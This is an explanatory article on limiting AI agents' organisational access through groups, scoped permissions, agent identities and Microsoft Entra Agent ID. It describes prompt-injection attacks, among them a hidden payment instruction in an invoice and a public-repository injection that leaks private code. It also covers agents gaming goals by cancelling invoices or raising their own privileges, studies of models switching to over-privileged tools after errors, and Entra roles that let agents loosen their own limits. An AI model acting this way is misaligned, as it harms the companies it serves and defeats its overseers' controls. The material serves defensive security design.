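# Limiting what AI agents can access in organisations: groups, scoped permissions and super-user accounts

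## Accounts, groups and permissions for AI agents

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that chooses and carries out actions through software tools. Companies use agents to answer customers' questions, write code, watch networks for intruders and move paperwork between departments. According to the survey in Aembit's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026), 67% of organisations use agents to automate tasks, and only 15% have none in production. These agents work inside systems that store records and make payments. Access control is the rules and checks that determine which records an agent may read, which operations it may carry out, and under what conditions.

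Microsoft's documentation for Entra, its service for managing company accounts, describes an agent as a language model, a memory, a set of tools and a loop. In the loop, the model repeatedly takes in information, reasons about it and picks the next action until the agent reaches its goal or a stopping point. The tools are ordinary software, such as a web search or a database query.

A fictional company uses an agent to match supplier invoices and draft payments (the numbers here are also fictional). When an invoice arrives by email, the agent reads it, looks up the purchase order and checks the warehouse's record of what was delivered. If the three agree, it drafts a payment, and a person in the finance team later releases the money. The model only produces text, such as "draft a payment of €1,200 to supplier 88", and the software around it turns that text into a request to the accounting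 system.

The accounting system handles this request like any other. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a whitepaper for the OpenID Foundation (South, 2025), treats an agent as another client application, so the receiving system still has to establish who is asking (authentication) and decide whether that party may do this particular thing (authorisation). The agent identifies itself with a token, a digital credential that lets its holder use certain permissions. The company's identity service issues the token when the agent signs in to an account. The accounting system reads the token, checks whether the account is allowed to do what the agent has requested, and allows or refuses the request.

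This check is valuable mainly because it sits outside the model. An invoice might contain a hidden instruction to pay someone else, which is called a prompt injection. The instruction can change what the agent tries to do, but not what the account is allowed to do, unless the account can edit permissions. Agents that operate a web browser by clicking, as a person would, are a partial exception. South warns that they bypass the controls companies built for requests between programs, though they still act through whatever account is open in the browser.

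### From account to permission

*Role-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues, 1996) defines a permission as approval for a particular kind of access to one or more objects. Under this definition, a permission can cover as much as a whole section of a network or as little as one field of one record. In the paper's accounting example, a company should be able to grant permission to credit an account without also granting permission to debit it. A scoped permission has limits of this kind built in, so it covers only named resources, operations or times.

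Organisations grant permissions to accounts. A service account is one that only software uses. A super-user account can do nearly anything in a system, such as root on a Linux server, Global Administrator in Entra, or a token with full control of a cloud service. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists "superuser" and "root user" as synonyms for *privileged user*, which it defines as someone authorised, and "therefore, trusted", to perform security functions that ordinary users may not. Inferring trust from authority made sense for a systems administrator whom the company had interviewed and hired, but it is harder to justify for an AI agent that reads email from strangers.

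Most companies grant permissions through roles and groups rather than to each account individually. A role is a named set of permissions, and a group is a named set of accounts that receive the same access. For example, the invoice agent's account belongs to a group, and the company gives that group a role that includes permission to create a draft payment.

Sandhu and colleagues explain why people shouldn't use "group" and "role" interchangeably, as they often do. On a Unix system, an administrator can easily list a group's members, but generally has to search the entire file system to find out what the group may do, because permissions are set on individual files. With a proper role, both are about equally easy to find out. A company that puts agents into groups needs to know who is in each group and what its members can do, but it often lacks the second piece of information.

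In the model of Sandhu and colleagues, one list pairs users with roles and another pairs roles with permissions. A user can exercise every permission in any of their active roles, so an extra role can add permissions but never remove them. Suppose the invoice agent lacks a single permission and an administrator fixes the problem by adding the agent to a second group that has it. The agent then also gets every other permission that group holds.

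### Least privilege, and how roles put it into practice

The standard rule for how much access an account should have is least privilege, one of eight design principles for secure systems that Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Under this principle, every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges that the job requires. They argued that this limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege.

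Two of the other principles support it. Fail-safe defaults means that an account has no access until someone grants it. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object, not only the first access.

Role-based access control (RBAC), which grants access according to the roles an account holds, made least privilege workable for people on a large scale. Administrators had previously written access lists for each user on each system, which NIST's *Role Based Access Control RBAC* describes as costly and prone to error. David Ferraiolo and Rick Kuhn formalised RBAC in 1992, and it became an American national standard in 2004. Under RBAC, a company works out which operations a job requires, bundles them into a role, and assigns people to it. When a clerk moves from purchasing to payroll, the administrator changes the clerk's role without editing any permissions. By 2010,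 according to an RTI International analysis that NIST cites, most users in enterprises of 500 or more worked under RBAC. NIST attributes its spread to lower administrative costs, so much of the adoption of least privilege seems to have been a by-product of saving administrators' time.

RBAC also helps with separation of duties, the practice of splitting a sensitive task so that no one person can complete it. Sandhu and colleagues use the example of a cheque that needs both an accounting clerk and an account manager. They note that RBAC can't enforce least privilege, because a security officer can give a role far more permissions than the job requires. It also doesn't control the order of events, such as the steps from a purchase requisition to a purchase order. They mention that a "user" could be an autonomous agent, such as a robot, but set the idea aside for simplicity.

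*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) argues that the 1975 principles should govern agents too. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) proposes giving agents roles, such as research analyst or compliance reviewer, much as companies do with staff. The role would fix which class of actions an agent may ever take, and a narrower layer of control would determine which tool it can use at a given step.

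Under least privilege, the invoice agent has only a few permissions. The table compares them with those of the finance group and an administrator in the same fictional company.

| Set of permissions | Size (made-up number) | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| What the invoice agent needs | 5 | Read invoices; read purchase orders; read delivery records; read supplier details; create a draft payment |
| What the finance group holds | 25 | Those 5, plus edit suppliers' bank details, release payments, cancel invoices, export the ledger, and 16 others |
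| What an administrator holds | 300 | Those 25, plus create accounts, change group membership, delete logs, and 272 others |

With 5 permissions, an agent fooled by a forged invoice can draft a bad payment, and someone in finance has a chance to catch it. With 25, it can change the supplier's bank details and send the money. With 300, it can also delete the record of doing so. A more careful company would split the finance group so that nobody could both edit bank details and release payments, but many real groups have gained permissions over time and allow both. Everything an agent could read, change or delete with its access is usually called its reach.

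Even the list of 5 allows more than it appears to. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) points out that a rule letting an agent reach the payments system does not specify which payments it may make. Permission to create a draft payment covers drafts for €1,200 and €1.2 million alike, unless someone has scoped it by amount or supplier.

### Three ways to give an agent access

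The quickest way for a developer to get the invoice agent running is to give it the credential of an account that already works, such as an administrator's account or a service account that several other programs share. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says such accounts usually come with long-lived credentials, which developers create and bury in configuration files, and standing privilege, which is access that is always active and that nobody reviews. The agent gets all the account's permissions, perhaps all 300, and the log shows only the account's name.

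*A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) describes a tidier version of this arrangement, in which a gateway keeps the target system's password away from the agent and attaches it only as a request passes through. When a person has asked the agent for something, the gateway first checks that this person may use the service account at all. This check prevents what security engineers call the confused deputy problem. Without it, a warehouse worker could ask the invoice agent for the company's ledger and get it, because the target system would check only the service account's permissions.

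With delegated access, the agent acts for a signed-in user and within that user's permissions. Microsoft intends this pattern for assistive agents, which people typically use through a chat window. If an accounts clerk starts the invoice agent, the agent has at most the clerk's 25 permissions, and the clerk can delegate fewer. South wants the token to identify both the person and the agent, so that the log records who authorised an action and what carried it out. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* notes that if the agent instead uses the clerk's password, every later log will show the agent's actions as the clerk's own.

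The remaining option is an agent identity, an account that the company creates for one AI agent, separate from any person's account. The invoice agent would sign in with its own account, belong to a group for invoice agents, and receive a role with its 5 permissions. Microsoft recommends this for agents that run in the background with no user present, and advises against giving an agent either an ordinary user account or a traditional application account. It says that sign-in rules designed for people work badly for software, and that routine reviews of staff access can remove an agent's access by mistake. It also says that traditional application accounts don't require a named human sponsor, and that their audit entries don't mark the actor as an agent. Microsoft sells a product that fills these gaps, but a company can check fairly easily whether they exist.

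In Aembit's survey, 52% of organisations use an application or workload identity for their agents, 43% use a shared service account, and 31% let agents operate under a human user's identity. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) adds that 36% give the agent a dedicated identity and 12% are unsure what they do. The shares add up to well over 100% because many organisations use several methods. Aembit sells identity software, so it has an interest in making the problem look large. Still, 68% of the organisations could not clearly tell an agent's actions from a person's, which is about what one would expect where agents share accounts with programs and people.

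### Where the limit should sit

Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, see a central difficulty in the fact that the permissions a job requires depend on the plan, which the agent chooses while it works. The invoice agent's list of 5 permissions, for example, was written before the agent had read any invoices. If a supplier then delivers half an order and bills for half, the agent might search old correspondence, email the supplier, or upload the order and the invoice to an outside service that compares them. Each option needs a permission that isn't on the list, and the upload would also disclose company records to a third party. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in the draft NIST paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, ask the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully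 predict at deployment.

Keeping the invoice agent out of the administrator's account would take away 275 of the 300 permissions. There are four views on how to limit an agent below that level. The first is to give the agent its own identity and make it a member of a defined group. The second is to tie its access to the person it works for, so that it can never do more than that person could. The third is to tie its access to the task through just-in-time elevation, in which the system grants extra access for one piece of work and then withdraws it automatically. The fourth is to give the agent broad access but check its actions, using guardrails that screen what it is about to do and people who approve the risky steps.

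## The case for keeping AI agents out of super-user accounts

The main argument for keeping an AI agent out of a super-user account is that limiting its access reduces the harm a company should expect from it. That expected harm is roughly the chance that the agent takes a wrong action, times the harm that its access allows. The company can only partly influence that chance, which depends on the model and on input from strangers, but it can decide what the agent has access to.

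More exactly, expected harm is a sum over all the wrong actions that the account permits:

expected harm per year = Σ (times per year the agent attempts an action) × (cost of that action)

Taking away a permission removes the terms that depend on it and leaves the others as they were.

Suppose the fictional company's invoice agent handles 10,000 invoices a year and takes a wrong action on 10 of them (these numbers are also invented). In nine cases, it drafts a bad payment. Finance catches most of these, so each costs an average of €90 in staff time and occasional overpayments. In the tenth, it attempts something outside its job, such as overwriting suppliers' bank details or deleting part of the ledger, which would cost €200,000 if it succeeded.

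| Made-up figures for one year | With the agent's 5 permissions | With an administrator's 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions attempted | 10 | 10 |
| Bad drafts, at €90 each | 9 | 9 |
| Wrong actions outside the job | 1, which the system refuses | 1, which goes through and costs €200,000 |
| Expected harm | €810 | €200,810 |

Narrow access makes the tenth action impossible but doesn't prevent the nine bad drafts, because an account that can draft a good payment can also draft a bad one. Harmful actions therefore fall by a tenth, while expected harm falls by more than 99%. Scoping mostly reduces the severity of what goes wrong, and it reduces the frequency only where the wrong action needs a permission that the agent lacks. A manager who judged scoping by counting the agent's mistakes would therefore greatly underestimate its benefit.

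The result depends heavily on the €200,000 figure, which is a guess. But even if the agent attempted the expensive action once a century instead of once a year, administrator access would still add €2,000 a year on average, more than twice the cost of all the bad drafts. The average also doesn't reflect that a company can absorb a bad draft every month or so but might not survive losing its ledger. The other 295 permissions don't help the agent match invoices, so they bring no benefit that would justify even a small risk.

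### Five routes to misuse

An AI agent can do harm through its access in several ways, and giving it an administrator's account makes each worse for a somewhat different reason. Six cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom describe most of these harms in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026).

The simplest risk is honest error. The invoice agent might mistake two suppliers with similar names for one company. If it had 5 permissions, it might draft a payment to the wrong supplier, but with 300 it could merge the two records and delete the "duplicate", along with the evidence that would have exposed the mistake. Agents with wide access were also involved in incidents at Amazon Web Services and the software company PocketOS.

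An agent that makes a mistake usually does something close to its job, but an attacker who controls its instructions through prompt injection will look for the most damaging thing the account permits. The account's worst permission therefore matters more than its typical one. Administrator access also undoes the main protection against injection, because the account can edit permissions. A hidden instruction can tell the agent to grant the attacker access first and do the damage later.

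A thief who steals the agent's token can send requests straight to the accounting system, so the model's training and instructions offer no protection. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that such theft is easier where organisations leave keys unchanged for long periods, share them among several agents or protect them poorly. The invoice agent's token would let the thief read invoices and queue drafts, which someone in finance could reject. With an administrator's token, the thief could create a new account and keep access after the organisation cancels the stolen token.

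Insiders can misuse an agent just by asking. The agencies imagine an agent that installs software updates and can write to any part of the file system on company devices. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a security patch everywhere and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. This is the confused deputy problem again, and the possible harm depends on the agent's permissions. If the agent is an administrator and nothing checks who is asking, everyone who can send it a message has an administrator's powers, including people the company had deliberately denied those powers.

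Finally, an agent can pursue its goal by means that nobody approved, which researchers call specification gaming. The agencies give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which turns off security updates because they cause reboots. Suppose the finance director tells the invoice agent to keep unmatched invoices below 1%. With 5 permissions, it has few ways to cheat beyond drafting payments it shouldn't. As an administrator, it could cancel the unmatched invoices or edit the delivery records to make them match. It could also add itself to more groups. The agencies want organisations to prohibit agents from changing their own privileges, but that is hard to enforce on an agent that is an administrator.

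### What shared accounts do to the record

All five routes look the same in a shared account's log. An entry might show that the account "finance-admin" changed the bank details of supplier 88 at 02:14. The agent may have misread an email or followed instructions in one, a thief may have used the account's token, an insider may have asked the agent to make the change, or an administrator may have been working late. Each explanation calls for a different response, but an investigator can't tell from the log which is correct.

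The company can't easily stop the agent either, because disabling the account also stops every other program that relies on it. Automatic detection is less effective too. Detection tools usually learn normal behaviour and flag departures from it, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out, but an account used by an agent, two scripts and a person has no very clear normal behaviour to learn.

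If the shared account also has administrator rights, anyone who misuses it can delete the log. The agencies recommend running agents without write access to logs and having a person review any request to delete audit records before it is carried out. Without a reliable record, a company also has to guess how often its agent goes wrong.

### A token that opens 40 tools

Real tokens can exceed what a task needs by about as much as the invoice agent's 300 permissions did. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant that works with GitHub, a service where companies store their code. The assistant connects through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to find and call tools. The user signs in with a "classic" personal access token that has the broad "repo" permission. This gives the agent about 40 tools,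 including 16 that can make changes, in every repository the user can access. The user then asks for a summary of the open issues in one repository, which takes two read-only tools.

The task needs only two of the 40 tools the token allows, and the excess access grows with the number of repositories. If the user can access 50 repositories (a hypothetical number), the token covers up to 2,000 combinations of tool and repository, of which the task needs two.

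Security researchers have demonstrated how an attacker could exploit excess access by placing a malicious instruction in a public repository. The instruction steered an agent into reading its user's private repositories and publishing what it found. According to Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, a fine-grained token that could only read the one repository would have prevented the attack. They also see why people choose a broad token instead, which saves them from stopping to arrange new access for each task. The next task may be to fix a failing build, which requires write access, and the one after that may involve another repository.

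Excess access was common before AI agents. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite one vendor's analysis, which found that accounts across several cloud services used only 1% of their permissions, and a study which found that 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed. Much of this excess did no harm, because an ordinary program uses only the permissions its code calls for. An agent, however, chooses its actions as it runs, and text from a stranger can influence those choices.

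The GitHub attack needed a combination of private data, content from an untrusted source and a channel to the outside, which the programmer Simon Willison named the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three breaks the attack. Without untrusted content, the attacker can't give the agent instructions; without private data, there is nothing worth stealing; and without an outside channel, the agent can't send the data out. The Agents Rule of Two, a design rule that Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa adopt, therefore forbids an agent from having all three in one session.

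The danger comes from the combination of permissions, so a reviewer who approves them one at a time can easily miss it. An agent that has read a private file also keeps the contents in its working memory after losing access to the file. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa therefore count all the access an agent has had since the session began, including access it no longer has.

A super-user account normally has two of the three already, since it can read sensitive data and open a channel to the outside. Reading one email from a stranger adds the third. The invoice agent with 5 permissions is safer, but not completely safe. It reads strangers' emails and suppliers' details, and the rule as Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa state it also counts any channel that changes records, which includes drafting a payment. The company then relies on the person who has to release the money.

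### Whether agents use power they don't need

An administrator's extra permissions would matter less if agents used them only when a task required them. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested this on 11 models in 544 simulated scenarios in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*. Each scenario has a task and six tools that can each complete it, three with modest privileges and three with much greater ones. In one scenario, the task is to change an employee's manager in the company's records. The lower-privilege tools go through the personnel system, with its checks and audit log. The higher-privilege tools write directly to the database, bypass the personnel department, or use master credentials to update every company directory.

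The agent has five turns, and the less powerful tools return temporary errors unrelated to permissions. Yang and colleagues counted a scenario as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool while a less powerful one remained untried. Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had the highest rate at 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

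Agents mostly choose over-privileged tools after more modest ones fail. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only 5 scenarios, but turned to one after trying one modest tool in 13 scenarios and after trying two in 35. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran the same scenarios on eight models and found that a powerful tool was the first choice in 0.2% to 12.9% of scenarios, depending on the model. They also ran three small models with the errors switched off. The rate of over-privileged tool use by one of these, Qwen3-30B-A3B, fell from 63.4% to 6.1%.

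The 30% figure describes what agents do when something breaks. The test made every limited-permission tool fail on its first call, so failures were more frequent than on most working days. But real systems do time out, and an agent that responds by using administrator-level access is a poor candidate for an administrator's account.

Neither training nor instructions reliably fixed the problem. Yang and colleagues took two models and applied safety training designed to make agents refuse harmful requests. Both became much better at refusing. Over-privileged choices fell slightly in one and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other. (Training aimed specifically at privilege worked better, but still left the rate between about 19% and 40% in three small models.)

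Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tried labelling each tool with its level of privilege and telling the agent to use the least powerful one that would do the job. Labels alone mostly delayed the use of powerful tools until the agent had tried all the less powerful ones. With both labels and the instruction, the large model Qwen3.5-397B completed 51.1% of scenarios without a powerful tool, up from 18.8%, but it still used one in 39.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 seldom used a powerful tool. Without any special instruction, it finished only about a fifth of the tasks, because it usually tried each less powerful tool once, reported the errors and stopped. The researchers conclude that labels are an easy addition to enforcement but can't replace it.

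Agents also take more power than they need when nothing has gone wrong, according to the benchmark *FORTIS* (2026). Some models preferred a broader tool because it had fewer required fields. When a request covered several items, other models chose a tool that spanned many resources instead of using a narrow one several times.

The main tool-choice experiments used simulated tools, and newer models have since replaced several of those tested. Neither team gave the same scenarios to people, who also turn to more powerful access when ordinary access fails. But the findings weaken the assumption in the table above that the agent attempts the same ten wrong actions under either account. If agents turn to powerful tools when more limited ones fail, an administrator's account will increase both the number of wrong actions and the harm they do. A restricted account prevents the agent from using any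 powerful tools that the account can't reach.

### What security bodies recommend

The six agencies reach a similar view but give no figures. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that agents' privileges "directly determine the level of risk they can introduce". Their main example is a hypothetical agent that approves purchases and writes to vendors. To reduce friction, the organisation gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only once, at deployment. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains all the agent's privileges, including the ability to change contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, and the audit log looks legitimate because a trusted agent took every action.

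The compromised tool was low-risk on its own but became dangerous because of the account it used. A security team that ranked tools by their intended function would have put it near the bottom of the list.

The agencies advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, this would probably rule out the invoice agent, which handles suppliers' financial details. The agencies seem to expect organisations to use agents for riskier tasks too, since they also explain how to control high-impact actions. They support the advice with scenarios but give no figures on how often these occur. They present it as a precaution while standards and testing methods are still immature.

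OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of software risks, uses the term "excessive agency" for a broader version of the problem. Its *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* lists three root causes: tools with functions the agent doesn't need, permissions broader than its task requires, and high-impact actions that nobody confirms. In its example, an assistant summarises a person's email using a plugin that can also send messages. A malicious email tricks the assistant into searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it to the attacker.

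OWASP offers three ways to prevent this. The developer can use a plugin that only reads mail, sign in with read-only permission, or require the user to press "send". The read-only permission still applies if someone later installs a more capable plugin. OWASP lists logging and limits on request rates separately, because they can reduce the damage but don't prevent it.

Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in the 2026 edition of the OWASP LLM Top 10. A vote of practitioners counts for three-quarters of the ranking, and data from 6,639 recorded incidents counts for the rest. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) describes the rise as the change on which the vote and the data agree most clearly. This is decent evidence that excessive agency causes real trouble, but a ranking can't show how much of the trouble came from administrator accounts.

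Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that prompt injection kept first place on OWASP's list of LLM risks, although it would have missed the top ten on incident data alone. OWASP says that few clean cases reach public databases because security teams fight injection hard. This may be right, but the count would also be low if practitioners overrated the risk. The case for narrow access holds either way, because errors, thefts and insiders remain risks. In OWASP's announcement of the new list (2026), the list's founder, Steve Wilson, says companies should assume that AI will sometimes fail or be fooled, and should put "enforceable controls" around what it can access and do.

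### Work that needs administrator rights

Some jobs do need an administrator's powers. An agent that can only read invoices can't patch servers, unlock accounts or restore a failed service. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, goes further in an article by the security company ReversingLabs. He argues that a system can repair itself only if its AI has enough agency to carry out the repairs, so restricting the AI leaves security gaps open and makes the organisation less safe. He adds that an agent behaves in a new way each time it runs, so nobody can approve its behaviour in advance.

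His second point is a stronger objection to approval steps and detailed rulebooks than to limits on what an agent can access. An organisation can keep an agent out of the payroll database without predicting what it would do there.

His first point is stronger, but jobs that need administrator rights seldom need all of them. The update agent in the agencies' scenario had to install patches, but it could delete the firewall logs only because someone had given it write access to everything. An agent that unlocks accounts may need only one of the 300 permissions. That permission has to be limited to ordinary staff's accounts, because an agent that can reset an administrator's password can become an administrator.

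Another option is to give the administrator rights to a simple program instead of the agent. OWASP advises against open-ended tools, such as one that runs any command, where a specific tool would do. If an agent has to restart a server, the company can write a short program that only restarts that server, and the agent can only trigger it. A fooled agent could still restart the server at a bad moment, but the company could recover from that disruption.

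For actions that require high privileges, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend just-in-time credentials and a fresh proof of identity before each privileged call. The agent can then do administrative work without keeping administrator privileges afterwards. They also recommend that a person approve actions where a mistake would do serious damage, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records.

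A few powers are hard to split into narrower permissions. An account that can change permissions can give itself all the others, and in a serious outage nobody knows beforehand which systems the repair will involve. Microsoft bars agents from certain administrator roles altogether. A company that gives an agent such power anyway is accepting the risk of an occasional disaster in exchange for faster repairs. That may well be reasonable on an isolated test system that the company can rebuild in minutes, but it is much harder to justify for the account that controls everyone else's access.

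## The case for giving agents their own identities and groups

An AI agent that can't use the administrator's account still needs an account. One view is that the company should create one for that agent alone, much as it would for a new employee. In a July 2026 post on its security blog, Microsoft recommends giving every agent a dedicated identity with a named owner, a written statement of "what it is allowed to do and why", and roles that cover only the data it needs. It advises developers not to reuse an existing service account or share one secret among several agents.

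One reason to give an agent its own identity is that a shared account must hold every permission that any of its users needs. If the fictional company's invoice agent needs 5 permissions and shares an account with a reporting script that needs 12 others, the account must hold all 17 as long as both use it, so the agent gets 12 permissions it doesn't need.

Reviewers can compare an agent's permissions with its written purpose. A reviewer who finds that an agent can export the ledger can't tell from the permission alone whether someone granted it by mistake, but a mistake is likely if the agent's written purpose is to match invoices and draft payments. If the purpose is unclear, the reviewer can ask the agent's owner. Microsoft describes investigations that stall even though the logs exist, because nobody had settled whether the agent was acting under its own identity, a user's, or a mixture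 of the two.

### What a group adds

Suppose the company runs 40 invoice agents, one for each subsidiary, and they all need the same 5 permissions. Granting the permissions to each agent separately takes 40 × 5 = 200 grants. If the agents share a group, the company makes 5 grants to the group and adds 40 members, for a total of 45 entries.

The larger benefit is that later changes are easier to make and check. If the company decides that the agents should no longer read delivery records, an administrator removes one grant from the group instead of 40 from individual agents, and can't overlook the agent in the Lisbon office. A reviewer can compare one list of permissions with the group's purpose, then check that all 40 members belong there. If the company adds a 41st agent to the group, it gets the same limits as the others.

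A mistake in the group's permissions also affects every agent in it. If an administrator mistakenly gives the group permission to release payments, all 40 agents can send money. The company therefore has to control who can edit the group at least as carefully as it controls the agents.

Groups also let a company write separation of duties as a rule, for example that no account may belong to both the group that drafts payments and the group that releases them. Software can check this rule whenever someone requests membership. Microsoft's *Design Identity Governance Access Controls for Agents* recommends such checks.

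However, the rule is weaker for agents than for people. Two clerks who handle the same payment each use their own judgement, but two agents that run on the same model and read the same forged invoice could easily make the same mistake, even if their accounts are in different groups. This is a good reason to have a person release payments.

### How Microsoft Entra Agent ID works

Microsoft built Entra Agent ID, the part of Entra that handles accounts for AI agents, largely around this view. It uses several linked objects:

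- An agent identity blueprint is a template for a class of agents, such as all the invoice agents.
- A blueprint principal represents the blueprint inside one company's directory and creates agents from it.
- An agent identity is the account that an individual agent normally uses.
- An agent user account is an optional second account for systems that accept only users, such as Outlook and Teams. It can have a mailbox, but it has no password.

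The agent identity has no password or certificate of its own either. The blueprint presents its credential to Entra and receives a temporary token for one agent identity. The agent identity then exchanges this for a token that the target system accepts. Compass Security, a firm that tested the product in May 2026, points out that the blueprint therefore has the credentials while the agent identity has the permissions.

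This arrangement is convenient because the company maintains one set of credentials for 40 agents. Microsoft also says that disabling the blueprint instantly shuts down every agent created from it. But a thief who obtains the blueprint's credential may be able to act as any of the 40. An agent that drafts payments and an agent that releases them should therefore have separate blueprints, or one stolen credential could defeat the separation of duties.

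An administrator can approve a permission once for the whole blueprint instead of separately for each agent. An agent inherits the permission only if the blueprint's settings allow it and an administrator has granted the permission to the blueprint principal. The "allAllowed" setting lets agents inherit every eligible permission the principal holds for a given system, so if an administrator later grants the principal another such permission, every agent under the blueprint gets it too.

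Compass found that inherited permissions don't appear when someone looks up the agent identity itself. Semperis' *Understanding and Preventing Entra ID Agent Identity Attacks* adds that audit tools may miss them too, because the stable version of Microsoft's programming interface left them out. A reviewer could look at an agent's account, see a short list of permissions and approve it without knowing about the rest. The complete list is a union:

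agent's access = direct grants ∪ inherited permissions ∪ access through groups ∪ access through roles

Microsoft divides responsibility for an agent between an owner and a sponsor. The owner handles settings and credentials. The sponsor, usually a manager or someone else on the business side, decides whether the agent is still needed and what access it should have. A sponsor can disable or delete an agent but can't change its settings. According to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a log of changes to Microsoft's documentation, sponsors also can't re-enable a disabled agent. A head of accounts payable who sponsors an agent can therefore stop it immediately but can't restart it if the security team has disabled it.

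Microsoft requires every agent identity to have a sponsor, but an owner is optional. This ensures that a name is on record, but not that the sponsor is attentive. Someone who creates an agent through an application without naming a sponsor normally becomes the sponsor by default. A group can also be a sponsor, but its members then share the responsibility, and each can assume that someone else is checking.

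Blueprint owners need more protection than their title suggests, because in Compass's tests an owner could change the blueprint's credentials. A junior developer who owns a blueprint therefore effectively controls whatever its agents can do.

An access package is a bundle of access with rules about who can request it, who must approve it and when it expires. Microsoft lets packages for agents contain group memberships, directory roles and permissions to call other programs. The agent or its sponsor can request the package, or an administrator can assign it directly. The company can require up to three stages of approval.

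As the expiry date approaches, Entra notifies the sponsor, who can ask for an extension. If the sponsor does nothing, the agent loses the access it got through the package, whereas it would keep an ordinary direct grant indefinitely. A forgotten extension can therefore stop a useful agent during the quarter-end close, which is annoying but much easier to notice than access that was never removed.

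Semperis writes that only agent user accounts can join groups, but Microsoft's instructions for access packages and Compass both say that agent identities can too. Neither kind of account can join a role-assignable group, which Entra uses to give people administrator roles. A company can therefore use groups to give agents access to ordinary systems and data, but it has to assign any directory role to the agent directly or through an access package.

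### Which powers Microsoft blocks

Microsoft says many powerful functions in Entra assume "a human administrator with careful intent", so it blocks agents from some of them. Even a company's own administrator can't override this. The table lists the main examples from Microsoft's documentation and from the tests by Compass and Semperis. Microsoft Graph is the interface programs use to reach a company's Microsoft data.

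| Kind of access | Blocked for agents | Still allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Entra directory roles | Global Administrator, Privileged Role Administrator, User Administrator | Exchange Administrator, SharePoint Administrator, Billing Administrator, AI Administrator, Windows 365 Administrator, Global Reader |
| Microsoft Graph permissions | Full control of all applications, all user accounts, or all role assignments | Updating all applications; scheduling who holds directory roles; reading all user profiles |
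| Azure roles, which cover servers and stored data | None that Compass found | Owner, which gives full control of the resources it covers |
| Groups | Role-assignable groups | Ordinary security groups, whatever access they carry |

Microsoft says that agents can hold only lower-privileged roles, "such as a reader role", but its June 2026 list of allowed roles has more than 80 entries, including the roles for managing a company's email and document storage. Semperis tried to give agent user accounts the 32 roles that Microsoft labels as privileged, and succeeded with three. It also succeeded with several roles without that label that it considers just as sensitive, including Exchange Administrator.

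Some of the roles allowed for agents can undermine the limits on them. Compass notes that a Windows 365 Administrator can manage security groups, so an agent with that role could change the groups meant to limit agents. In the same tests, an AI Administrator could make every change to blueprints that Compass tried, including changes to their credentials. A company that wants its agents to stay within their groups shouldn't give them either role.

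Compass also tried to give an agent identity 1,041 permissions across 79 systems, and Entra blocked 97 of them, or about 9%. The percentage means little by itself, because any list that long includes many harmless permissions. It is more worrying that Compass classed six of the allowed Microsoft Graph permissions as dangerous, and that some allowed permissions have much the same effect as blocked ones. For example, Entra blocks the permission to read and write all applications but allows the permission to read and update them, which still lets an agent make sensitive changes.

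Microsoft's block is therefore a backstop, and a company needs its own, longer list of permissions that no agent may have. The tests took about two weeks, and Compass warns that the product is changing quickly, so the exact counts may already be out of date. The people who manage agent identities also need limits. The Hacker News reported that in April 2026 Microsoft patched a flaw that had let holders of the Agent ID Administrator role take over accounts unrelated to agents.

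Amazon Web Services (AWS) lets each customer set such a ceiling. An administrator can attach a permissions boundary to an account, and the account's own policies then work only where the boundary also allows the action:

access = (what the account's policies grant) ∩ (what the boundary allows)

The boundary still limits what agents can do if someone later adds a policy that is far too broad. Parkinson and colleagues point out that AWS also classifies every action as List, Read, Tagging, Write or Permissions management. A company can leave all Permissions management actions out of its agents' boundary, so that the agents can't raise their own access. An AWS boundary protects only customers who write a good one, whereas Microsoft's fixed block protects even those who have never thought about the problem.

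### The invoice agent, from creation to removal

The fictional company starts with one invoice agent. A developer creates a blueprint called "invoice matching", becomes its owner and names the head of accounts payable as sponsor. The blueprint's recorded purpose is to match supplier invoices with orders and delivery records and to draft payments. The developer leaves its inherited permissions empty so that a reviewer has one fewer place to check for permissions.

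The developer then creates the agent identity. Suppliers send invoices by email, so the agent also gets an agent user account with a mailbox.

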